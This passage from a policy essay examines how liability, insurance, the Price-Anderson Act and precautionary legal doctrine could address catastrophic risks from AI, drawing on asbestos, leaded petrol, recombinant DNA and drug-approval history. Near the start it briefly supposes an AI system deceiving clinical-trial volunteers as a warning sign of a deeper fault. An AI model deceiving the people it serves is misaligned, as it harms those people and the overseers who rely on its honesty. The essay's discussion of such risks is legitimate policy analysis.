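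On this reasoning, the $2 billion award in Weil's clinical trial is large enough only if releasing such a system is certain to lead to a case. In the interview, he talks about spreading the missing liability across the cases that courts can compensate, which would allow larger awards when such cases are rare. He also accepts that the method works poorly if developers can be confident that warning cases won't occur.

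The small accidents also have to resemble the large one. An AI system that deceives trial volunteers may reveal a fault that could later cause a disaster. But the developer might respond to a court judgment by stopping the system from lying in clinical trials without fixing the underlying fault. In the online discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that companies might eliminate the small harms that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore base punitive damages partly on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This remedy is sensible, but a jury would have to judge something that specialists dispute.

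US courts would also have to change their practice. They currently allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in an AI case. Judges are also reluctant to approve awards many times the victim's loss, partly because of constitutional guarantees of due process. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. He says state courts or legislatures could make the reform, and some precedents support high ratios. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't override a limit that judges find in the Constitution.

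Weil expects juries to estimate the risk with help from rival experts, and he thinks their errors matter little if they are right on average. This holds only if companies can pay what juries award. If half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $4 trillion, the average award would be $2 trillion, but a company worth $1 trillion would pay only $500 billion on average. His better argument is that any policy on a catastrophic risk relies on an estimate of its size, and a jury has at least seen how the system failed.

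Timing is another difficulty because a powerful technology may spread before the first case reaches a verdict. Weil replies that developers will change their conduct if they expect to be liable, provided legislators have already made the rules clear. He therefore recommends legislating early, even though the payments come after harm. Dickinson would leave the matter to judges, but Weil worries that they may move too slowly.

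The scheme would not cover some dangers even if it worked. Weil mentions developers abroad, whom a US judgment may not reach, and government hackers whom a private company can't keep out. He also describes a company that helps its foreign rivals catch up by publishing a model, which leads another developer to rush out an unsafe system to stay ahead. No court would plausibly hold the first company liable for the resulting harm.

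### Insurance and payment in advance

Compulsory insurance makes a potential injurer pay for part of the risk before any accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected payment is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of about $5,000. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected damages if he were uninsured.

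He would be unlikely to buy this cover voluntarily, because most of the premium pays for damages he could never have paid himself. The trillion-dollar company would also be unlikely to buy full cover against a $100 trillion loss, because 99 percent of the premium would protect other people.

Careful customers pay lower premiums only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Shavell notes that insurers can check fairly easily whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well it trains its operators. When insurers can't observe care, insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for the accident. An insurer of advanced AI would have to judge whether a system is hiding dangerous behaviour, which even its developers may not know.

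Insurers also run out of money. Weil says current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, pointed out that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Weil agreed that the order of magnitude was right, though courts tend to award less. A $100 trillion catastrophe would cost about 10,000 times that policy limit. An insurer that promised to pay such a sum would be judgment proof itself, so it would have little reason to charge for the full risk.

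A tax on the risk avoids this limit because the company pays for the expected harm rather than the whole disaster. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in pollution damage. It could not pay for the damage, but it could pay a $10,000 tax. Similarly, a company worth $1 trillion could pay $100 billion for a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The government would collect the tax before any disaster, so the method could apply even to extinction. Weil doubts that officials could work out how much risk each step in AI development adds. The objection is fair, but it also applies to insurance premiums, which insurers have to set before any harm occurs.

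### The Price-Anderson Act

The US has used a mixture of liability and insurance for nuclear accidents since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that the Act encouraged private investment by capping how much a plant's owner could owe after an accident. The cap for commercial plants was initially $560 million. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, the government promised $500 million of this, and the owners pooled their resources to obtain the other $60 million in private insurance.

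The industry now carries much more of the cost. Owners of large reactors must buy $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the covered reactors pay into a shared pool in yearly instalments. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the maximum as $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion, the most the industry can owe.

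The pool can pay victims more than a single owner might be able to, but it gives each owner only a weak reason to be careful. In an accident that did $100 billion of damage, the industry would pay about 16 percent. The owner of the failed reactor would contribute the same $165.9 million as every other reactor's owner, or less than 0.2 percent of the damage, though it would also lose the plant. Each owner also has some reason to press the others to be careful, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

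Whether the arrangement has made nuclear power safer is disputed. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that its Price-Anderson promises to cover its contractors' liability support safe practices. But the department was defending a programme it runs, and its claim does not concern commercial power plants. Economic theory suggests that a cap on liability weakens safety, because an owner who bears less of the loss has less reason to prevent it. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

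Weil himself says that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas, but the plants also had to follow detailed federal safety rules, so it is hard to tell from their record how careful the owners would have been without either the rules or the cap. Abolishing the cap might achieve less than its critics hope, because an owner worth $20 billion could not pay more than that.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggest Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. They think tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules in place. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but no one can yet write rules that would make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to remain liable for the worst outcomes. His objection is a good reason not to cap their liability, but it doesn't show that liability can replace regulation,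 because developers would still be unable to pay for those outcomes.

### Which harms liability can deter

Liability may be enough to deter harms that an injurer or its insurer can pay for, provided that victims can trace the harm and win in court. At $10 million a life, a company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for 100,000 deaths. A start-up with $50 million and no insurance could pay for five. If both could build the same dangerous virus, liability would stop deterring the start-up at a far lower death toll than the large company. Legislators therefore need to consider who could cause a harm as well as how severe it would be.

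When a harm would cost somewhat more than the injurer can pay, liability can still help if the law requires insurance or a shared pool and insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Safety rules are then needed for the part of the risk that nobody would pay for.

Ordinary liability fails as a deterrent to catastrophes that kill tens of millions of people, and it fails completely for extinction. The punitive damages Weil proposes could make developers more careful about both, but only if smaller accidents are likely and reveal the same fault, and if courts will award very large sums. A legislator who wants to rely on these damages would have to change the law before the first such accident, and would still need other protection in case a catastrophe came without one.

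## How existing legal doctrine ties early action to the severity of harm

Where damages can't deter a disaster, a court or a regulator has to restrict the dangerous activity beforehand. Judges have had to decide how strong the evidence must be to justify such a restriction. In two American pollution cases of the 1970s, they accepted weaker evidence because the feared harm was grave. Later cases limited this approach, and international and European law have their own versions of it. None of the American pollution cases involved a danger near the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so applying them to catastrophic risks takes some extrapolation.

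### Asbestos in the lake and lead in the air

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The waste contained fibres that resembled asbestos. Inhaling asbestos was known to cause cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing it did. Asbestos workers had somewhat more stomach and bowel cancer than other people, perhaps because they coughed up dust and swallowed it. Experiments on rats gave conflicting results. One medical witness said he could draw no scientific conclusion, but as a doctor he thought the fibres should not be in the water.

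In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a judge's order, issued after a 139-day trial, that the company stop its discharges at once. The court found that harm was not "more likely than not", but held that the evidence raised a "reasonable medical concern". That was enough to make the company end the pollution within a reasonable time, but not to close the plant immediately. Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* reports that the plant produced 12 percent of the country's iron ore, and that the court thought the danger too uncertain and too distant to justify the economic damage of a shutdown.

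The judges thus decided whether to act separately from how drastically to act. The reasonable time turned out to be long. In October 1976, the appeals court upheld a July 1977 deadline for ending the discharges, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976). The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency* gives the federal deadline as April 1980, after a long dispute over where on land to put the waste. At 67,000 tons a day, five more years of discharges would total about 120 million tons.

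In the 1976 ruling, the appeals court also upheld fines against the company because the waste had discoloured the lake. It refused to treat medical concern as proof of the "material adverse effects" that the company's permit prohibited, so the same medical evidence could support a preventive order but not a penalty for harm already done.

The second case concerned lead in gasoline. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 it ordered refiners to cut lead over five years. Manufacturers argued that the agency first had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. Two of the three appeals judges who first heard the case set the rule aside. They reasoned that only past events could convincingly prove a potential harm, which is close to Dickinson's position that innovation should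 proceed until it demonstrably causes harm.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed an earlier panel decision by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger has two "reciprocal elements", probability and severity, so either a small risk of a great harm or a great risk of a smaller harm can count as a danger. He reasoned that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided", and warned that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation".

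Taken literally, inverse proportion means that even a very unlikely catastrophe can justify a rule if it is severe enough. If a 10 percent chance of 1,000 deaths is enough, then so is a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths, or a chance of about 1 in 80 million that everyone will die. In a footnote, Wright confined the principle to "reasonable limits" and cited an earlier case in which judges thought the worst kind of reactor accident so improbable that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention. He set no minimum probability, leaving that to the facts of each case.

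Wright also relied on the text of the Act. Another section required proof of an actual "adverse effect" before the agency could begin a mandatory nationwide programme of air-quality standards. Wright thought this stricter condition reasonable because the programme would be so disruptive. Congress had allowed earlier action on fuel additives, and the court followed that distinction.

### Significant risk and the benzene limit

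In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but the agency had not found that it did so at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* recounts that Justice John Paul Stevens remarked at the oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." Industry won the case, and Stevens wrote the leading opinion.

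The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980 without a majority agreeing on all the reasons. Four justices held that the agency first had to find a significant risk at the existing level of exposure. Three of them added that it had to show that such a risk was more likely than not to exist. They did not require scientific certainty, and said the agency need not wait for deaths. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour significant.

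The conflict with *Ethyl* is narrower than it looks, because "more likely than not" applied to the existence of a significant risk, not the harm itself. An agency could regulate a one-in-a-thousand risk if it was fairly sure the risk existed, even though each exposed worker would probably be unharmed.

But the test could still stop a regulator whose experts disagree about whether a risk exists. Suppose the pessimists believe a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the optimists believe it has none, and she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the pessimists are right. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 4 percent, which is very large for a harm of that size, and under *Ethyl* she would have a strong case. Under a literal reading of the three justices' opinion, she might lose, because it is more likely than not that no risk exists. Her best answer would be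 that the 4 percent chance is itself the significant risk. The justices had no reason to consider this argument in the benzene case.

Meeting the requirement also took time. OSHA did not issue a new limit of 1 part per million until 1987, after producing numerical estimates of the risk.

### Treating a small risk as zero

Agencies can also err by dismissing a danger, and courts have been lenient when they do. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major actions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume, when considering those effects, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. One description quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) says this assumes no effect on humanity for at least 250,000 years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental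 group, complained that the Commission's figures hid how uncertain the assumption was.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court noted that the Commission had considered the uncertainty and had used cautious figures elsewhere in the same analysis. It also said that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Phillips-Robins observes that the Court has, in some circumstances, let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

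Courts deferred to agency expertise both in *Ethyl*, where the agency wanted to act early, and in *Baltimore Gas*, where the agency wanted to set a risk aside. In these cases, the severity of the potential harm did more to permit early action than to require it. A legislature that wants an agency to act on a remote catastrophe would do better to write that duty into the statute than to expect courts to infer it.

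### Injunctions before harm

People who fear a harm can also go to court themselves to stop it, in a claim called *quia timet*, Latin for "because he fears". In the United States, the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the test for a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the trial. The plaintiff must show that she is likely to win the case, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest. In *Winter*, which concerned the Navy's use of sonar near whales, the Court rejected a more lenient test under which a mere possibility of irreparable harm was enough.

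Severity matters most when the court balances the hardships. In 1986 Posner, by then a federal appeals judge, expressed the choice as a formula. A court should grant the injunction if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Under one formula for preliminary injunctions, a court should grant the order if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe before the trial, an expected loss of $100 billion, and stopping it until then would cost the laboratory $1 billion. If the court counts the whole expected loss as Hp, the formula supports an injunction even when the plaintiff has only about a 1 percent chance of winning.

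She would probably fail under *Winter*, because a harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening is not likely. She could argue that exposure to the risk is itself a harm, but a judge might not accept that. The governments that sued Reserve Mining were in a stronger position because they had already been through a full trial and relied partly on a water-pollution statute that the court read as covering potential harm. Legislators can make early court orders easier to obtain by passing such a statute before the danger arises.

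### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. They claimed that its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating small black holes or strangelets, a danger Posner had also discussed. They argued that US agencies, which had helped pay for the machine, had broken the National Environmental Policy Act by failing to assess the danger. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars.

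The judge dismissed the case that September, about two weeks after the first beams went round the machine. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the collider, so she found no "major federal action" for the Act to cover. In August 2010 an appeals court ruled against Wagner on a different ground, that he lacked standing (the right to bring a case) because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that an order against US agencies would not have stopped a European machine. By then the collider had been running at record energies for almost five months.

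Claims in Europe also failed. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in 2008. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that the German government should act against the experiments. The court reasoned that the complainant still had to explain how the experiments could cause the alleged harm, even when that harm was the destruction of the Earth.

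The German court's answer responds sensibly to claims about tiny probabilities of vast losses. It resembles Phillips-Robins's requirement of a convincing explanation in words, and it would screen out invented disasters without excluding new ones. The American rulings are less reassuring because neither depended on whether the collider was safe. If leading physicists had put the chance of disaster at 5 percent, the United States would still have paid less than a tenth of the cost, and the court would still have had no power over CERN.

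A court could more easily establish jurisdiction over a dangerous private laboratory inside the United States. But the National Environmental Policy Act applies to federal agencies, so it would not require an environmental review if a company used its own money and needed no federal permit. A plaintiff would have to sue under another law and still persuade the court that her fear was more than speculative.

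### The precautionary principle in law

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. This threshold is much lower than catastrophe, since the loss of a single fishery could meet it. Under the principle, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle requires less than people often assume, because it does not specify which measure to take or when, and a government can still refuse a measure that costs too much. The declaration is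 not a binding treaty, although many environmental treaties contain similar language.

The European Union's treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of its environmental policy, and its courts also apply the principle to public health. The treaties don't specify how severe a potential harm must be for the principle to apply. In guidance issued in 2000, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as new evidence arrives.

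A European court tested the principle in 2002, when the drug company Pfizer challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. Officials feared that the drug would breed resistant bacteria that could infect people, though scientists disagreed about the risk. The court upheld the ban. It said that authorities may act before a risk has fully materialised, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. When they decide how much risk is acceptable, they should consider how severe the harm would be and whether it could be reversed. European judges therefore make much the same trade-off as the court in *Ethyl*, and they require a minimum standard of scientific evidence that the collider claims would probably not have met.

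### The claimed duty to regulate AI

Principle 15 limits one excuse for delay, and EU law permits early measures. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that states have a duty to regulate AI. They claim that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. On their account, scientific uncertainty about AI can't excuse a state from that duty to protect, so it has to regulate.

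A court ruling and a UN committee's position support the part about the right to life. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* that the authorities had violated the right to life by failing to act on what they knew. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must address "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. But the explosion was a local danger with a known cause, and it is much less clear that extinction from a future AI system is reasonably foreseeable in the legal sense.

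The weakest step is the claim that precaution is already a general legal duty that covers AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle "remain debated". In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether the principle had become a general rule of international law, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards its becoming one. Even a settled duty of precaution towards the environment would not automatically apply to software. The claim that a duty exists for AI is also weaker if governments do not believe they have one.

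In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must use due diligence, meaning the care that a responsible government would take, to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The required care depends on factors such as the state of the science, a country's resources and the measures available to it. The Court called the standard for climate change stringent because of the seriousness of the threat, so severity can increase what international law requires of a state. It also repeated that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone prevention.

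But the opinion is about greenhouse gases, and the judges could rely on a broad scientific consensus that doesn't exist for AI risk. They used precaution to interpret states' existing duties, whereas Druzin and colleagues need it to be an obligation in its own right. Due diligence also requires a proper effort, not success. If that duty did extend to AI, a state might satisfy it for now by studying the risk and requiring companies to report dangerous results. The opinion is a reasonable basis for arguing that governments shouldn't ignore the danger, but a poor one for claiming that they are already breaking the law by not passing a particular statute.

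### Early action under old statutes

An American agency that wants to act on a new danger without waiting for Congress has to find authority in an existing statute. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made this harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to support a plan to cut carbon emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled against the agency, six to three, under what it called the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress.

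This doctrine can hinder early action against a severe danger. A regulator who fears a catastrophe may need to restrict an important industry broadly, and the broader the restriction, the more clearly a statute must authorize it, even when many lives are at stake. In January 2022 the Court blocked an OSHA rule that required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests. OSHA had issued the rule under its power to set emergency standards and estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives. The majority said that weighing the lives saved against the rule's burdens was not its role, and that Congress had given the agency power over workplace dangers, not public health in general.

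*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller rules too. For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For example, since the 1980s the EPA has treated some genetically engineered microbes as "chemical substances" under a 1976 law on toxic chemicals. If a company challenged that reading today, a court could consider the agency's view but would have to reach its own conclusion.

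*Ethyl* might survive *Loper Bright* better than its date suggests. The D.C. Circuit said that it owed the EPA considerable deference, but it also concluded independently that the agency had read "will endanger" correctly. Congress then removed much of the doubt in 1977 by amending this part of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute.

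Supporters of these rulings argue that elected legislators should make the largest choices about risk, and that an agency shouldn't claim sweeping powers under an old law. That is a fair constitutional argument, but the rulings delay any response that needs new powers. Congress can shorten the delay by giving an agency clear power in advance and specifying what evidence would allow the agency to use it. Under an existing statute, an agency can defend a duty to report test results more easily than a broad restriction, but it still has to show that the statute covers the technology.

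## What past technologies show about late law and early law

Legal doctrine leaves governments much freedom over when to act, and their timing has varied widely. They restricted asbestos and leaded petrol only after decades of damage. They acted sooner on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, and on untested medicines. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous comes closest to a catastrophic risk, because one escaped virus might kill tens of millions of people.

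| Technology | First credible warning | First lasting rule | What people knew by then | Estimated cost of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (UK) | 1898 | 1931, on factory dust | Dust scarred workers' lungs; the cancer risk was still unknown | About 34,000 victims in the Netherlands from a ban in 1993 instead of 1965 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1973 | Lead had killed workers; harm from exhaust was in dispute | No direct estimate; total loss of about 824 million IQ points |
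| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1971 | 1976, for federally funded work | A possible danger, but no known injury | No accepted estimate |
| New medicines (US) | 1937 | 1938 for safety, 1962 for effectiveness | Two drug disasters, at home and abroad | Equal to a 5–10 percent tax on medicines, in one disputed estimate |
| More dangerous pathogens (US) | 2011 | 2014, a pause in federal funding | Altered bird flu could spread between ferrets | Unknown |

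### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. The next year Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, that Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906 and said employers were by then doing more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos-related disease off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked whether the other nine workers had died.

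By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. British officials carried out the first proper health study only at the end of the 1920s. They found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 workers, and in 66 percent of those with at least 20 years in the job. These figures were probably too low, because people too ill to work had already left. The government issued the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report.

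Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, leaving out the workers who installed insulation, and officials brought two prosecutions in 37 years. The danger proved worse than anyone had known in 1931. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. A few months' exposure could cause the disease, which appeared on average about 40 years later. Britain adopted a complete ban on asbestos in 1998.

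Gee and Greenberg cite forecasts of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years, but these include deaths that no realistic law could have prevented. A Dutch study for Greenpeace gives a better measure of the effect of delay. It estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims projected for the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace was campaigning on asbestos, but 1965 is a fair date because most experts had accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

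A ban in 1898 would have been much harder to defend. Builders valued asbestos for fire protection, and Deane had shown only that the dust was harmful, not how harmful. But she had also described the mortality statistics needed to measure the harm, and Gee and Greenberg think officials could have begun long-term surveys of workers then. A duty to keep such records would have cost little and might have led to the dust rules many years earlier.

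The asbestos case also weakens the hope that legislators will learn from small harms in time. Asbestos killed people one by one, in factories that officials could visit, and legislators still took a century to ban it. Gee and Greenberg trace part of the delay to what they call the "latency lacuna". Factories kept reducing dust, so the industry could blame illness on past conditions, and it would take another 20 to 40 years to learn whether the new conditions were safe. Liability also came late. The profits of Turner Brothers, the main British manufacturer, peaked in 1965, but the company did not agree to pay up to £1 billion in claims until 1994.

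### Leaded petrol

Doctors knew lead was a poison long before anyone added it to petrol. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In 1922, before the compound went on sale, a scientist in the US Public Health Service warned that cars would spread lead dust along busy roads.

In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. The US Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that years of wider use might cause illness that a study of a few months could not detect, and asked for government research to continue. Congress did not fund that research, and the industry funded most of the work for the next forty years. Federal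 law did not limit the lead in petrol until the Environmental Protection Agency's 1973 order, which the court upheld in *Ethyl*.

The committee's decision was defensible on the evidence it had. The worse mistake was leaving a provisional decision in place for half a century without making anyone responsible for reviewing it. By 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson was arguing that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Strong evidence that ordinary exposure lowers children's intelligence came only in 1979, six years after the order.

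Once the law finally limited lead in gasoline, the average American's blood lead fell quickly, by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980. Some of this was luck. New cars had catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and they needed unleaded gasoline because lead ruins a converter.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as small children. It puts the total loss at about 824 million IQ points, or roughly two and a half points for every American alive that year. An earlier law against leaded fuel would have prevented only part of this loss, and the estimate depends on applying the results of smaller studies to the whole population. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the loss is very large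 for a fuel additive that refiners could replace.

The European Environment Agency points to the imbalance that Sunstein described, in which precautions cost money now and their benefits come later. It adds that the harm from inaction is harder to see. In 1925, for example, refiners knew how much money a ban on leaded gasoline would cost them, but no parent knew that a child had lost three IQ points.

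### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biologist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain genetic experiments until they understood the risks better, and researchers appear to have complied.

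About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the research could resume under containment that matched its likely danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976, but the guidelines bound only the institutions it funded. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, halted some of the research for several months and then passed its own ordinance in 1977.

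No one had been injured, but the scientists acted because they could describe how an epidemic might start and could not rule it out. They also arranged to test the risk. In one set of experiments, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The results, published in 1979, showed that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

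Decades of genetic engineering have caused no known epidemic, so a critic could call Asilomar a false alarm. That record is good evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe, but it exists only because NIH relaxed the rules. A permanent ban would have prevented scientists from producing it. The pause set some laboratories that studied tumour viruses back several years, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the whole effort a mistake. Nobody has produced an accepted estimate of the loss. The pause can't have held up every application for long, because human insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

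The guidelines were easy to loosen for reasons that other technologies may not share. NIH could amend them without going to Congress, which considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. The scientists under restraint understood the risk best and had a strong incentive to run the tests that would get the restrictions loosened. They were few, and most depended on public grants. Such restraint does little to stop a determined rival, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union was secretly building a biological weapons programme that used the same techniques.

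The guidelines are still in force in amended form. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and set fewer requirements for low-risk work.

### Drug approval after 1962

American drug law tries to prevent harm before it happens, but it grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used that law in 1960 and 1961 to refuse to clear the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children in other countries. The FDA counted 17 such cases in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken the drug abroad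 or received samples in trials.

The thalidomide scandal helped to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling after 60 days if the agency had not objected.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 drug amendments did more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 afterwards. He weighed the benefits of the missing drugs against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones. To estimate that waste, he checked whether doctors had been more likely before 1962 to lose interest in new drugs as they gained experience with them, and he found little sign of this. He concluded that the law cost patients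 as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

His critics questioned both sides of this calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had also fallen in Britain, though less sharply than in the United States, so regulation could explain only part of the American decline. FDA officials said that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones.

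Peltzman's measure of waste also relies on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 suggests that doctors often didn't notice. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for years.

Later evidence still supports his point that delay can kill. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the quicker approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. This is a good argument for reviewing drugs quickly, but it doesn't show that patients would gain if companies no longer had to produce evidence for those reviews.

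The case shows that caution has drawbacks. But a bad drug harms only the people who take it, and the manufacturer can withdraw it. Trials also test the drug on a few thousand volunteers before millions of people take it. Peltzman's result therefore applies best to technologies whose harm can be limited in the same ways.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

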